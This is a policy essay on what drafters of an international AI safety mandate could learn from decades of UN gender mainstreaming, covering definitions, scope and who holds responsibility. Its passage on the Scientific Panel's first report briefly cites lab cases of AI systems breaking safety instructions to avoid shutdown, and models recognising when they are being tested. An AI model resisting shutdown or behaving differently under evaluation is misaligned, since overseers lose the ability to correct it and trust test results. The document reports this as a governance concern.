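# Lessons from gender mainstreaming for embedding safety across international AI governance

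## Gender mainstreaming and the international AI bodies

Gender mainstreaming means assessing how each policy and programme will affect women and men, and acting on the result, in all areas and at all levels of an organisation's work. The United Nations has required it of its agencies and programmes since the 1990s, and many governments have since written national plans that apply the idea to war and peace. Gender mainstreaming is an example of a cross-cutting mandate, an instruction that binds every unit of an organisation or system, whatever its main job. For example, a peacekeeping department and an agency that sets standards for telephone networks both have to attend to gender equality.

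Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar problem of organisation. Around ten international bodies, forums and networks now deal with AI, and several of them have another main job, such as education, human rights or technical standards. AI safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm from AI systems, whether caused by accident, misuse or loss of human control, concerns all of them but is the main job of very few. Nobody has yet given them a common instruction on it. Evaluators have tracked the instruction to mainstream gender for almost three decades and recorded what organisations adopted, funded, measured and changed, so anyone drafting an equivalent for AI can consult that evidence first.

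### From Beijing to the scorecard

In September 1995 the UN held its Fourth World Conference on Women in Beijing, where 189 governments adopted the Beijing Declaration and Platform for Action. The Platform covers twelve areas of concern, including poverty, health, violence, armed conflict and the media. For many of these areas, the governments asked policymakers in similar terms to mainstream a gender perspective, so that "before decisions are taken, an analysis is made" of the effects on women and on men. The timing is essential to the idea, so an agency that studies a road's effects only after building it has not met the request.

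The Platform left the term loosely defined. In July 1997 the Economic and Social Council, which coordinates the UN agencies' economic and social work, supplied the definition still in use. In its agreed conclusions 1997/2, the Council described mainstreaming as "assessing the implications for women and men of any planned action", including laws and programmes, in every area and at every level. The Council also called it a strategy for building women's and men's concerns into the design, implementation, monitoring and evaluation of policies so that both benefit equally, and named gender equality as the ultimate goal.

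So the definition combines a procedure with a goal, but an agency can assess every project it runs without reducing inequality. The Economic and Social Council seems to have foreseen some of this risk, because it attached conditions. Agencies were not to assume that any issue was gender-neutral. Responsibility lay with the highest levels of each organisation. The work would need staff and money, beyond existing resources if necessary.

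The Security Council extended gender mainstreaming to armed conflict on 31 October 2000, when it unanimously adopted resolution 1325. The Council urged governments to bring more women into decisions about preventing and ending wars, asked parties to conflicts to protect women and girls from sexual violence, and agreed to include a gender perspective in peacekeeping. Most of the resolution's verbs are soft ("urges", "calls on", "encourages"), and it contains no penalty for governments that ignore it. Within countries, the main instrument for implementing it became the national action plan, in which a government sets out how it will carry out the Council's resolutions on women, peace and security.

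In 2006, nine years after the definition, the UN's Chief Executives Board endorsed a system-wide policy on gender equality and the empowerment of women. The board brings together the heads of the UN's agencies, funds and programmes under the Secretary-General. They accepted that a strategy without indicators, timetables and assigned responsibilities had not been enough. In 2012 the board endorsed the instrument that the policy called for, the UN System-wide Action Plan (UN-SWAP). It is a scorecard on which each UN entity (an agency, fund, department or institute that reports separately) rates itself every year. UN Women, an agency that the General Assembly created in 2010, runs it.

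The UN took seventeen years to get from the Beijing commitment to a common way of checking on it. That may have had more to do with the politics of the period than with cross-cutting mandates themselves. But it is the gender case's only example of the full sequence, and anyone who proposes a similar path for a fast-moving technology has to account for how long it took.

### The twin-track approach

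When everyone is responsible for a subject, it can easily end up neglected. For this reason, the Economic and Social Council added in 1997 that mainstreaming did not remove the need for programmes aimed specifically at women, or for gender units and focal points (staff who handle a cross-cutting subject for their unit, often alongside other duties). UN practitioners call this combination the twin-track approach, in which ordinary programmes take gender into account and dedicated programmes work directly on gender equality.

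At an agency that pays for village wells, for example, mainstreaming means that before the engineers choose a site, they find out who fetches the water and who sits on the committee that will decide where the well goes. A dedicated programme might train women to run for that committee or help them register land in their own names. The engineers have the larger budget and reach more villages, but the dedicated staff know the subject and are most likely to notice when the engineers stop asking these questions.

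An agency that runs only dedicated programmes spends most of its money without considering gender. If it relies only on mainstreaming, a manager short of funds can close the gender unit by arguing that gender is now everyone's work. Running both tracks does not remove the tension, because a specialist unit gives other staff a reason to leave gender to the specialists. But it does make someone responsible for objecting when gender is neglected.

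As of December 2026, AI safety has something like a dedicated track, made up of a scientific panel and several government institutes that test AI models. But the mainstreaming track, in which bodies with other main jobs would have to consider safety in all their AI work, hardly exists. How much anyone could build on the present bodies depends on what their founders allow them to do.

### The UN bodies and their powers

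The UN General Assembly created two of the international AI bodies together on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Governments had promised both a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the UN's Pact for the Future.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for a three-year term, from February 2026 to February 2029. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one report a year, and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. They can also write shorter thematic briefs. The report must be "policy-relevant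 but non-prescriptive", so it cannot tell governments what to do. The General Assembly did not give the Scientific Panel power to test models, demand information from companies or make rules. Governments adopted the resolution creating the Scientific Panel by consensus, but approved its members in a recorded vote of 117 to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

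The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss international cooperation and compare practices. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is first on the General Assembly's list of seven topics, followed by gaps in capacity, social and cultural implications, compatibility between national approaches, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open-source software. The meeting makes no binding decisions and ends with a summary that its two Co-Chairs write under their own responsibility.

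The Panel and the Dialogue are both limited to the non-military domain, so neither may take up AI in weapons or military command. This slightly weakens the comparison with gender mainstreaming, which resolution 1325 brought into the UN's work on war.

The Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO lead jointly, coordinates the UN's own agencies. It can pool expertise, draft common guidance and, under resolution 79/325, help to staff the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", but it cannot give agencies orders. A system-wide instruction on AI safety would most plausibly come from its parent body, the Chief Executives Board. The Board has issued this kind of instruction before, when it endorsed the gender policy in 2006 and the scorecard in 2012.

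The two lead agencies have their own AI programmes. ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, publishes technical standards that are voluntary for governments and firms unless a national law or a contract makes them compulsory. It also hosts the annual AI for Good summit. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the 2026 summit covered AI testing and benchmarking and the security of AI agents. A new commission of about 44 heads of state, agency chiefs and technology executives also met there for the first time. Its stated priority was the 2.2 billion people still offline.

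UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, bases its AI work on its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation includes a chapter on gender. UNESCO has used the Recommendation to develop two tools, which assess a country's readiness for AI and the ethical impact of a particular system. Governments can choose whether to use them. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

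### Bodies outside the UN

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles are recommendations and cover robustness, security and safety. The OECD also runs the reporting side of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large advanced economies began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The G7 wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Participating developers answer a questionnaire about their risk management, and the OECD publishes the answers. This is self-reporting, as UN-SWAP is, but the participants are mostly companies and are not required to report. The G7's commitment to the process looks uncertain. Tanner and colleagues note that officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but that G7 leaders did not mention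 the process in the texts they issued at Évian in June.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only instrument in this survey that would legally require governments to manage AI risks. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the Convention for signature in September 2024, including to non-European countries. States that ratify it must identify, assess and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which covers much of AI safety and much outside it. The Convention excludes national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified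 it.

The government institutes that test AI models formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The British and American members had already dropped "safety" from their own names and are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. The network has no authority over them, and their access to unreleased models depends largely on agreements with the companies. The American centre, for example, signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and, as Tanner and colleagues report, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The network is probably the most technically skilled of the bodies described here, but it is small, and most UN members are outside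 it.

The newest of these bodies is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories describe it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that aims for AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

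Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China was the first of them to ratify. The organisation was still setting up its operations, and the spokesman said its work would centre on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the global South. The RCC, an association of communications authorities from the former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. Safety is among the objectives, but none of those functions is specific to safety.

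### The Panel's first report and the first Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months into its members' term. Its Co-Chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The Panel warned above all that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision) will follow their instructions. It cited laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also reported that leading models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested, which makes the test results less trustworthy.

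The Panel relied on an estimate that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. By November, the research group METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Both rates are uncomfortably fast compared with the seventeen years between Beijing and the scorecard.

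The Panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to act well but may be too late by the time they have it. Two of its findings on governance bear directly on a cross-cutting mandate. First, dozens of instruments already exist for embedding ethics and human rights in AI systems, but they are fragmented and rarely measure effectiveness in the real world. Second, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Officials can't follow an instruction to consider safety unless someone can recognise a safety problem. On gender, a conscientious official could at least begin by counting who benefits from a programme. The equivalent first step for a frontier AI model requires technical staff and access, and the Panel found both concentrated where companies build AI.

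These findings come from a summary of existing research, and the members say only that they broadly agree with them. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

Governments heard the findings within the week, at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's account of the Co-Chairs' Summary, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Other accounts give higher figures, up to 4,200 participants and all 193 member states. Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a discussion on AI.

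"Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the meeting's four thematic clusters, but none of the four areas of emerging convergence that the Co-Chairs identified was devoted to safety in the sense of preventing accidents, misuse or loss of control. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists those areas as the promise of AI for development weighed against its risks, the need to close divides in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation.

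The consultations before the meeting support the same conclusion. They drew over 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a serious obstacle because only governments could vote a safety mandate through the General Assembly. It may not prevent a mandate, though, since a country that cannot test AI systems may regard the means to do so as both capacity-building and safety.

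Human rights do not offer easier common ground. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns reviewed the delegations' statements. They found explicit references to human rights in the statements of the EU, Australia and Uruguay, but none in those of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. They thought universal access to AI technology was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

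### Guterres's call and the 2027 calendar

On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At its close, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The UN News text in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wanted it to include shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency requirements; independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models; and support for countries that need help applying these measures.

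Accounts of the call differ. In the UN News text, Guterres asks member states to "begin discussions". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop the framework within a year, and an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), gives the same deadline. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that cooperation meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. The call binds no government, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so pressing it will be up to his successor.

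Even if governments met the deadline, such a framework would differ from a safety mandate. It would mainly cover what states require of powerful AI systems and the companies that make them. A safety mandate would set out what international bodies must do in their own AI work when they write standards, fund projects and advise ministries. Gender mainstreaming involved both kinds of commitment: governments accepted duties of their own at Beijing in 1995, and the Economic and Social Council addressed the UN system's duties two years later. A framework could likewise help bring about a mandate, or it could take up all the available attention.

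The next fixed date is 3–4 May 2027, when the second Global Dialogue meets in New York. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page names Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as Co-Chairs. Resolution 79/325 requires them, unlike their predecessors, to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The result feeds into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates to September 2027. At that review the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The first Co-Chairs recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", so agreement on priorities by then would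 itself be an achievement. Still, the review is the first scheduled chance for governments to write a safety mandate into the UN's AI arrangements.

No such mandate exists today, and the closest measures fall well short of one. General Assembly resolution 79/325 addresses the whole UN system, but it only "encourages" agencies to consider the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, and only in their capacity-building efforts. In 2022 the Chief Executives Board endorsed principles for the ethical use of AI in the UN system, including safety and security. These principles cover the AI that UN organisations themselves use, but not what they fund, recommend or standardise for others.

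A safety mandate would, hypothetically, require international bodies to assess and reduce AI safety risks in all their AI work. Evaluators have observed what happened to the gender mandate, but any conclusions about a safety mandate are inferred from their findings, and are weaker where the two subjects differ. The question is whether such a mandate could change the AI bodies' decisions, and which features of the gender mandate its drafters should copy, repair or leave out.

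## Deciding what a safety mandate covers

The drafters of a safety mandate would first have to decide what counts as safety. The Economic and Social Council's 1997 definition of gender mainstreaming only partly answered the equivalent question, leaving agencies to work out what equality would mean for a port or a vaccination campaign. Practitioners and scholars have argued ever since about whether an agency can comply by adding gender to its existing goals or has to change the goals themselves.

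### Adding gender or changing the goals

Rounaq Jahan's *The Elusive Agenda* (1996), an article based on her 1995 book about donor agencies, distinguishes an integrationist approach from an agenda-setting one. An integrationist agency fits gender into its existing sectors and procedures. Under the agenda-setting approach, women help decide the agency's goals, so it may have to redirect money and programmes.

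*Mainstreaming Gender or “Streaming” Gender Away* (Mukhopadhyay, 2004) illustrates the difference between integration and agenda-setting with an example from farming. An integrationist agriculture ministry makes sure that its advisers visit women as well as men and that its farming methods suit the work women do. But the women may have rights to the land only through their husbands, which advisers can't change. Agenda-setting would mean campaigning for women's land rights, which the ministry may never have considered part of its job.

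Jahan found that donors and governments mostly accepted the parts of the agenda that required no structural change. They funded projects for women when advocates could promise quick economic returns or progress towards another goal, such as slower population growth. They were less responsive on property rights and decision-making. Agencies also monitored whether gender policies had been adopted more than whether women's lives had improved. Even the drafters of a constitution for the European Union, who had an obvious opportunity to set new goals, took the integrating approach, according to Lombardo (2005), in *Integrating or Setting the Agenda?*

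*Introduction to the Research Handbook on Gender Mainstreaming*, by Ahrens, D'Agostino and colleagues, describes a continuing debate among scholars over whether gender mainstreaming changes who holds power or "merely subordinates" equality to institutions' existing priorities.

Under an integrationist safety mandate, a development agency would keep promoting AI as before and add a risk check to each project. Under an agenda-setting mandate, the agency might stop promoting certain systems until somebody can test them properly. Governments would probably pass the integrationist mandate more easily, and it could catch many faults. But an official who checks projects one at a time is poorly placed to conclude that the agency is promoting the wrong kind of project.

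### What vague wording gains and costs

A vague definition helps governments agree because each can read its own policy into the text, but it makes work harder for the staff who later have to apply it. Mukhopadhyay, who advised governments and aid organisations on gender, complained that mainstreaming did not specify what its users were responsible for ensuring. At a conference her department organised in 2002, a representative of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, said it would be better to talk about women's, children's and men's rights, because a right makes clear what staff have to achieve.

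People tend to interpret a vague mandate as something easy to count. The director of Cambodia's largest human rights organisation told Mukhopadhyay that he understood gender mainstreaming to mean hiring more women, and he had adopted a target of 30 per cent of staff, which pleased his donors. The target may have been a good one, but it was a poor measure of whether the organisation had become better at defending women's rights.

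Vague wording can also help an agency claim that its work is finished. The Dutch embassy in Yemen was funding a project to help the agriculture ministry reach women farmers, whom male advisers could not approach. When the embassy had to cut its budget, it ended the project on the grounds that gender "had been mainstreamed".

In *Sowing the Seeds of Its Own Failure*, Meier and Celis (2011) sorted Belgian policies since 1995 into procedural, substantive and combined types. Belgium moved from mainly procedural policies towards combined ones, so governments can repair a weak definition. But Meier and Celis concluded that mainstreaming became a formal exercise when officials had a rational procedure to follow but no equality objective to achieve with it.

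Defenders of broad wording can reply that no central drafter knows every agency's work. Ahrens and colleagues note that mainstreaming prompted research into space policy, climate change and food systems, where people had often overlooked gender. A closed list written in 1995 might well have left out space policy. A broad term also lets each agency connect the subject to its own aims. When Mukhopadhyay compared Ethiopian ministries in 2002, the education ministry was doing far better on gender than the agriculture ministry. Education staff had shown that their ministry could not meet its overall targets without educating more girls, while the agriculture ministry was mainly pursuing commercial farming.

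The Ethiopian case supports broad wording only up to a point. The education ministry's leaders also backed its women's department, so the fit between the goals may not explain all of the difference. The agriculture ministry worked under the same national policy on women, which suggests that flexibility helps most where an agency already has a reason to act. A children's agency has such a reason in AI, but an agency that judges itself by how many countries adopt AI has an incentive to define safety as whatever does not slow adoption.

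In *Gender Mainstreaming*, Carolyn Hannan argues instead that the strategy has never received the investment it needed, so it is premature to say that it failed. She may be right about the money, but the two explanations overlap, because it is hard to estimate the cost of a duty that nobody has specified.

### Broad and narrow meanings of AI safety

The UN has already described safe AI in broad terms. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, titled "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable ...", without a vote. It described such systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and privacy, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible. The resolution covers only non-military AI.

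The resolution also calls on states to mainstream "a disability, gender and racial equality perspective" in policy decisions on digital technology (Baroni and Padovani, 2025, *AI, democracy and gender equality*). It has no matching instruction for safety, although "safe" is the first adjective in its title.

An official can't easily apply the Assembly's description to a particular system. A translation tool might be reliable and protect privacy, but produce output that nobody can explain. The resolution doesn't rank these qualities or set a minimum level for any of them. Its breadth does let very different campaigns cite it. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups cited the resolution when they asked for bans on social scoring, biometric mass surveillance, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that makes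 chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse.

Narrower definitions focus on severe harm. For its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British government concentrated on two kinds of risk from the most capable general-purpose models, misuse and loss of control. When it renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. California's 2025 law on frontier models defines catastrophic risk more exactly, as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

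A company's lawyers can apply the Californian definition, which is a large advantage over the Assembly's. But the definition suits a law that covers only a handful of developers. Most UN agencies will never train a frontier model, so a cross-cutting mandate that used this definition would require almost nothing of most of the bodies it covered.

### What governments said at the Dialogue and after

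The first Global Dialogue did not settle the scope or priorities of AI governance, as its Co-Chairs acknowledged. The Center on International Cooperation likewise says that governments and companies lack consensus on the risks, the safeguards needed and who should set those safeguards.

Several speakers wanted at least a common vocabulary. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, the transcript of the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, the Costa Rican co-chair warned that countries cannot responsibly transfer an AI system for health care or courts if they define risk in incompatible ways. Costa Rica proposed that governments work on shared terminology, comparable risk classes and compatible incident reports before the 2027 meeting. Japan's representative was more optimistic, saying that officials comparing the G7's Hiroshima framework with the guidance of ASEAN, the association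 of Southeast Asian states, had found some gaps but many more points in common.

Different sets of rules may use the same word but require different things. A speaker from the technology company Infosys said his firm had tried to match AI rules automatically and failed. For example, "transparency" in standards from ISO, the international standards body, means a model is explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it means a company can produce logs and other evidence. The two rules have much the same intent, but a company could satisfy one and break the other.

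Many governments cared more about capacity-building than safety, and had put it first in the consultations beforehand. The UN Innovation Network reports that the Dialogue's areas of convergence included the idea that countries need "capacity, not access alone", which CADE says meant the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI. Legal scholars writing in EJIL: Talk! found that delegations often asked for coordination but said little about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security.

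Governments repeated these priorities at the General Assembly in September. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI and that South Korea proposed a global hub so that no country would miss its basic benefits. Pakistan supported calls to pace the development of frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Drafters should take that warning seriously, because many governments will have good reason to vote against a safety duty that lets rich countries withhold systems without helping anyone else to test them.

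Agreement may be easier to reach on particular safeguards than on a ranking of priorities. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing* reports that transparency, accountability and human oversight ranked high across all groups in the same consultations. A mandate that specified human oversight of certain decisions could therefore have a better chance of agreement than one that asked governments to put safety above development.

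### Everyday harms and catastrophic risk

The case for including discrimination in a safety mandate begins with the harm AI systems already do. Swali (2023), in *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit*, argued that talk of catastrophe distracted from these harms. She cited recruitment tools that recommended fewer women and models that missed liver disease more often in women than in men. Cupać (2025), in *The Gender Code*, adds that many small individual harms can accumulate into a systemic one. Risk frameworks built around separate, measurable incidents may miss the systemic harm.

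There is also a practical argument for a broad mandate. Staff in an aid agency are much more likely to encounter a biased screening tool than an AI system that escapes human control. If the mandate excludes the problems they encounter, they may never get into the habit of asking about AI risks.

The argument against a broad mandate is that it would dilute attention to the worst risks. The Scientific Panel found that people who can assess advanced AI are scarce, and a steady flow of complaints about everyday harms could take up all their time, while a catastrophe that has not yet happened produces no complaints. Assessing severe risks also takes different skills, since an audit for bias will not reveal whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. If an agency reports on everything under one heading, good work on privacy can hide a failure to examine the severe risks. Human rights law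 and institutions also already address discrimination, while far fewer institutions deal with loss of control.

The argument that a broad mandate dilutes safety work is strong for a few specialists, but weaker for thousands of procurement and programme officers who could not usefully switch to testing frontier models. So drafters could write two duties, with separate reporting on each. One would forbid a body to proceed while a risk of severe harm remains uncontrolled. The other would require it to assess and correct discrimination and other everyday harms. Agencies would still argue over which duty applied in borderline cases, but they would have to do so publicly.

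### Buying a tool for food aid

Suppose that an agency wants to buy an AI tool to decide which households receive food aid. The tool ranks families by need, using survey answers and mobile-phone records. In this hypothetical case, a narrow mandate covers severe harm from any cause, a broad one adds discrimination and everyday harms, and an aspirational one asks the agency to "strive for" safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Before the agency could use the tool, each would require the following:

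| | Narrow | Broad | Aspirational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms to examine | Wrongful refusals on a large scale; leaks that expose families to armed groups | The same, plus unequal errors between groups, loss of privacy and refusals without reasons | None in particular |
| Work to do | Test the tool on past emergencies; try to break into it; rehearse a return to manual lists | The same, plus compare errors by sex, disability and language; consult recipients; set up appeals | Add a sentence to the contract or the project document |
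| Finding that stops use | Staff cannot detect or reverse a large failure in time | The same, or a serious inequality that the vendor cannot correct | None |

A hypothetical example shows what the broad mandate could add. Women head 20,000 of 100,000 eligible households. The tool wrongly refuses 5 per cent of those households and 1.25 per cent of the rest, which is 1,000 in each group and 2 per cent overall. If the agency treats wrongful refusals as a severe failure only once they reach 3 per cent, the tool passes under the narrow mandate, even though households headed by women are four times as likely to be wrongly refused food. An agency under the broad mandate would find this gap before anyone went hungry, but it would need more time, and delay also matters in a famine.

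The example is also a reason not to copy the Californian definition. The ranking tool is probably not a frontier model, and wrongly refusing food is not conduct the law lists, so the definition would not cover even a failure that starved hundreds of people. For bodies that mainly buy, fund or recommend AI, drafters would do better to define severe harm by what happens to people than by the type of model.

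### Tests for a usable definition

Drafters could try out a proposed definition on real purchases and projects before asking governments to adopt it. The gender evidence and the disputes over AI suggest these tests:

1. Officers in different agencies, given the same file, agree on whether the mandate applies. This matters because the UN's agencies mostly work on AI separately: the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* transcript records 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 entities, of which only 87 involved more than one entity.
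2. The text names a result for people as well as a procedure for staff, which Meier and Celis found missing in Belgium.
3. At least one possible finding would stop or change a project.
4. An agency cannot comply by meeting a convenient substitute, such as the number of staff it has trained.
5. Key terms lead to the same checks under the main existing rules, or the text states where they differ.
6. A government without its own testing laboratory can see what it would gain.

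For example, drafters might propose that before buying, funding or recommending an AI system, a body must show that it can detect and reverse any failure that threatens people's lives, liberty or means of subsistence. That wording passes the second and third tests and covers the food-aid tool. It would probably fail the first, because officers would disagree about how much evidence is enough, and it fails the sixth unless the mandate also provides the testing that poorer countries lack.

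## Choosing who is responsible

Officers will disagree about how much evidence is enough even when a definition is well drafted, so a mandate also has to specify who decides. UN organisations have tried several ways of assigning responsibility for gender, usually in combination. A lead agency develops common methods and presses other agencies to use them. A specialist unit gives an agency its own experts, and focal points give each department someone to ask. A senior committee brings the subject to the managers who control staff and budgets.

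Most of the evidence on these arrangements covers which posts exist and whom their holders report to. Much less of it covers whether the arrangements change decisions, and some of the best evidence on that comes from the World Bank.

### Coordinating agencies that UN Women cannot command

The General Assembly formed UN Women by merging four bodies, according to *Review of management and administration in the United Nations Entity for Gender Equality* (Hoshino and al-Musawi, 2024). The Assembly asked the new agency to lead and coordinate the UN system's work on gender equality, support governments and run its own programmes. But the World Food Programme, for example, has its own executive director and governing board, and UN Women can't order either to redesign a food project.

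UN Women therefore tries to get its methods into procedures that other agencies already follow. In a supplementary paper, UN inspectors Hoshino and al-Musawi describe how it did this with the gender marker, a code that shows how far a project or budget line aims at gender equality. UN Women led a working group on the marker inside the Chief Executives Board's finance network, and trained and advised the staff who had to apply the code. In November 2022 the marker became one of the UN's mandatory standards for financial data. UN Women supplied the expertise, but finance officers probably complied because the code had become part of their ordinary reporting. A safety check could spread the same way if it were part of the forms procurement officers complete before signing a contract.

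UN Women has had more trouble staffing its coordination work. The inspectors found that the division responsible was among the most thinly staffed at headquarters and its director was not a formal member of most of UN Women's management committees. Donors preferred to fund other work, partly because the results of coordination are hard to show.

In the field, few people worked on coordination full time, and the inspectors describe it as "the responsibility of all UN-Women personnel". Regional offices had combined coordination and strategic planning in a single post. The 2024–2025 budget funded six full-time coordination specialists, one in each regional office. So even the agency that exists to promote gender equality found that it needed to assign specific people to a duty all its staff shared. About 70 countries have a UN country team but no UN Women office, and a plan to put gender coordinators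 on those teams stalled for lack of money.

UN Women also runs projects in fields where other agencies work. Its managers told the inspectors that no mandates overlapped, but field staff described practical difficulties in dividing the work. Agencies also sometimes compete for the same funds, and an agency is not well placed to coordinate its rivals neutrally. The inspectors concluded that UN Women needed more authority and resources, and wider recognition of its role. Drafters of a safety mandate could avoid part of the problem by choosing a coordinator that does not compete for AI projects.

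### Gender units and the rank of their heads

Gender units are common inside the agencies, but their heads are often junior. UN Women's *UN-SWAP 2.0 Summary, Analysis and Key Insights 2018-2024* reports that 57 of the 75 entities that completed the annual scorecard in 2024 had gender units, but staff at grade P-5 or above headed only 17 of those units.

The UN grades its professional staff from P-1 to P-5. Directors rank above them, at D-1 and D-2, followed by assistant secretaries-general and under-secretaries-general. A P-5 post normally requires at least ten years' experience and often involves running a section, while a P-4 post requires about seven. Directors usually run the divisions whose projects a gender unit would question, so a P-4 head of unit has to persuade people at least two grades higher. This gap makes the unit depend heavily on support from the organization's leaders.

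A junior specialist can still have influence with access to the right people. UN Women's *UN-SWAP 2.0 /3.0 Reporting Cycle 2024* asked entities about three kinds of access. Those without a gender unit could answer for an equivalent, such as a focal point. The table shows how many answered yes:

| Type of entity | Entities | Head of unit joins senior management meetings | Head of unit reports directly to senior leadership | Senior gender committee or equivalent |
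|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds and programmes | 14 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| UN Secretariat | 40 | 26 | 27 | 25 |
| Specialised | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Technical | 11 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Training and research institutes | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 75 | 49 | 52 | 44 |

That leaves 26 entities where the head of the unit did not join senior meetings and 23 where the head had no direct reporting line. Technical entities stand out because eight of the eleven gave the head a direct line but only four included the head in meetings. A direct line lets a specialist raise concerns about decisions they know of, while attending meetings also lets them learn about decisions in time to change them. For AI, attending meetings matters more than having a direct line, because a specialist who isn't there may not hear of a system until the agency has signed the contract.

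These figures probably overstate the entities' performance. They are self-reported, and "joins meetings" covers anything from weekly to twice-yearly attendance. Some entities counted an ordinary management meeting or a working group as their senior committee. Of the entities that answered no, several said the head of the unit was too junior to attend, and others said they were too small to have such a post.

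According to Secretariat departments, managers can't easily move a badly placed gender unit because the General Assembly effectively approves where it sits and whom it reports to. If governments wanted safety staff to report directly to the head of a department, they would do better to decide this when they create the posts.

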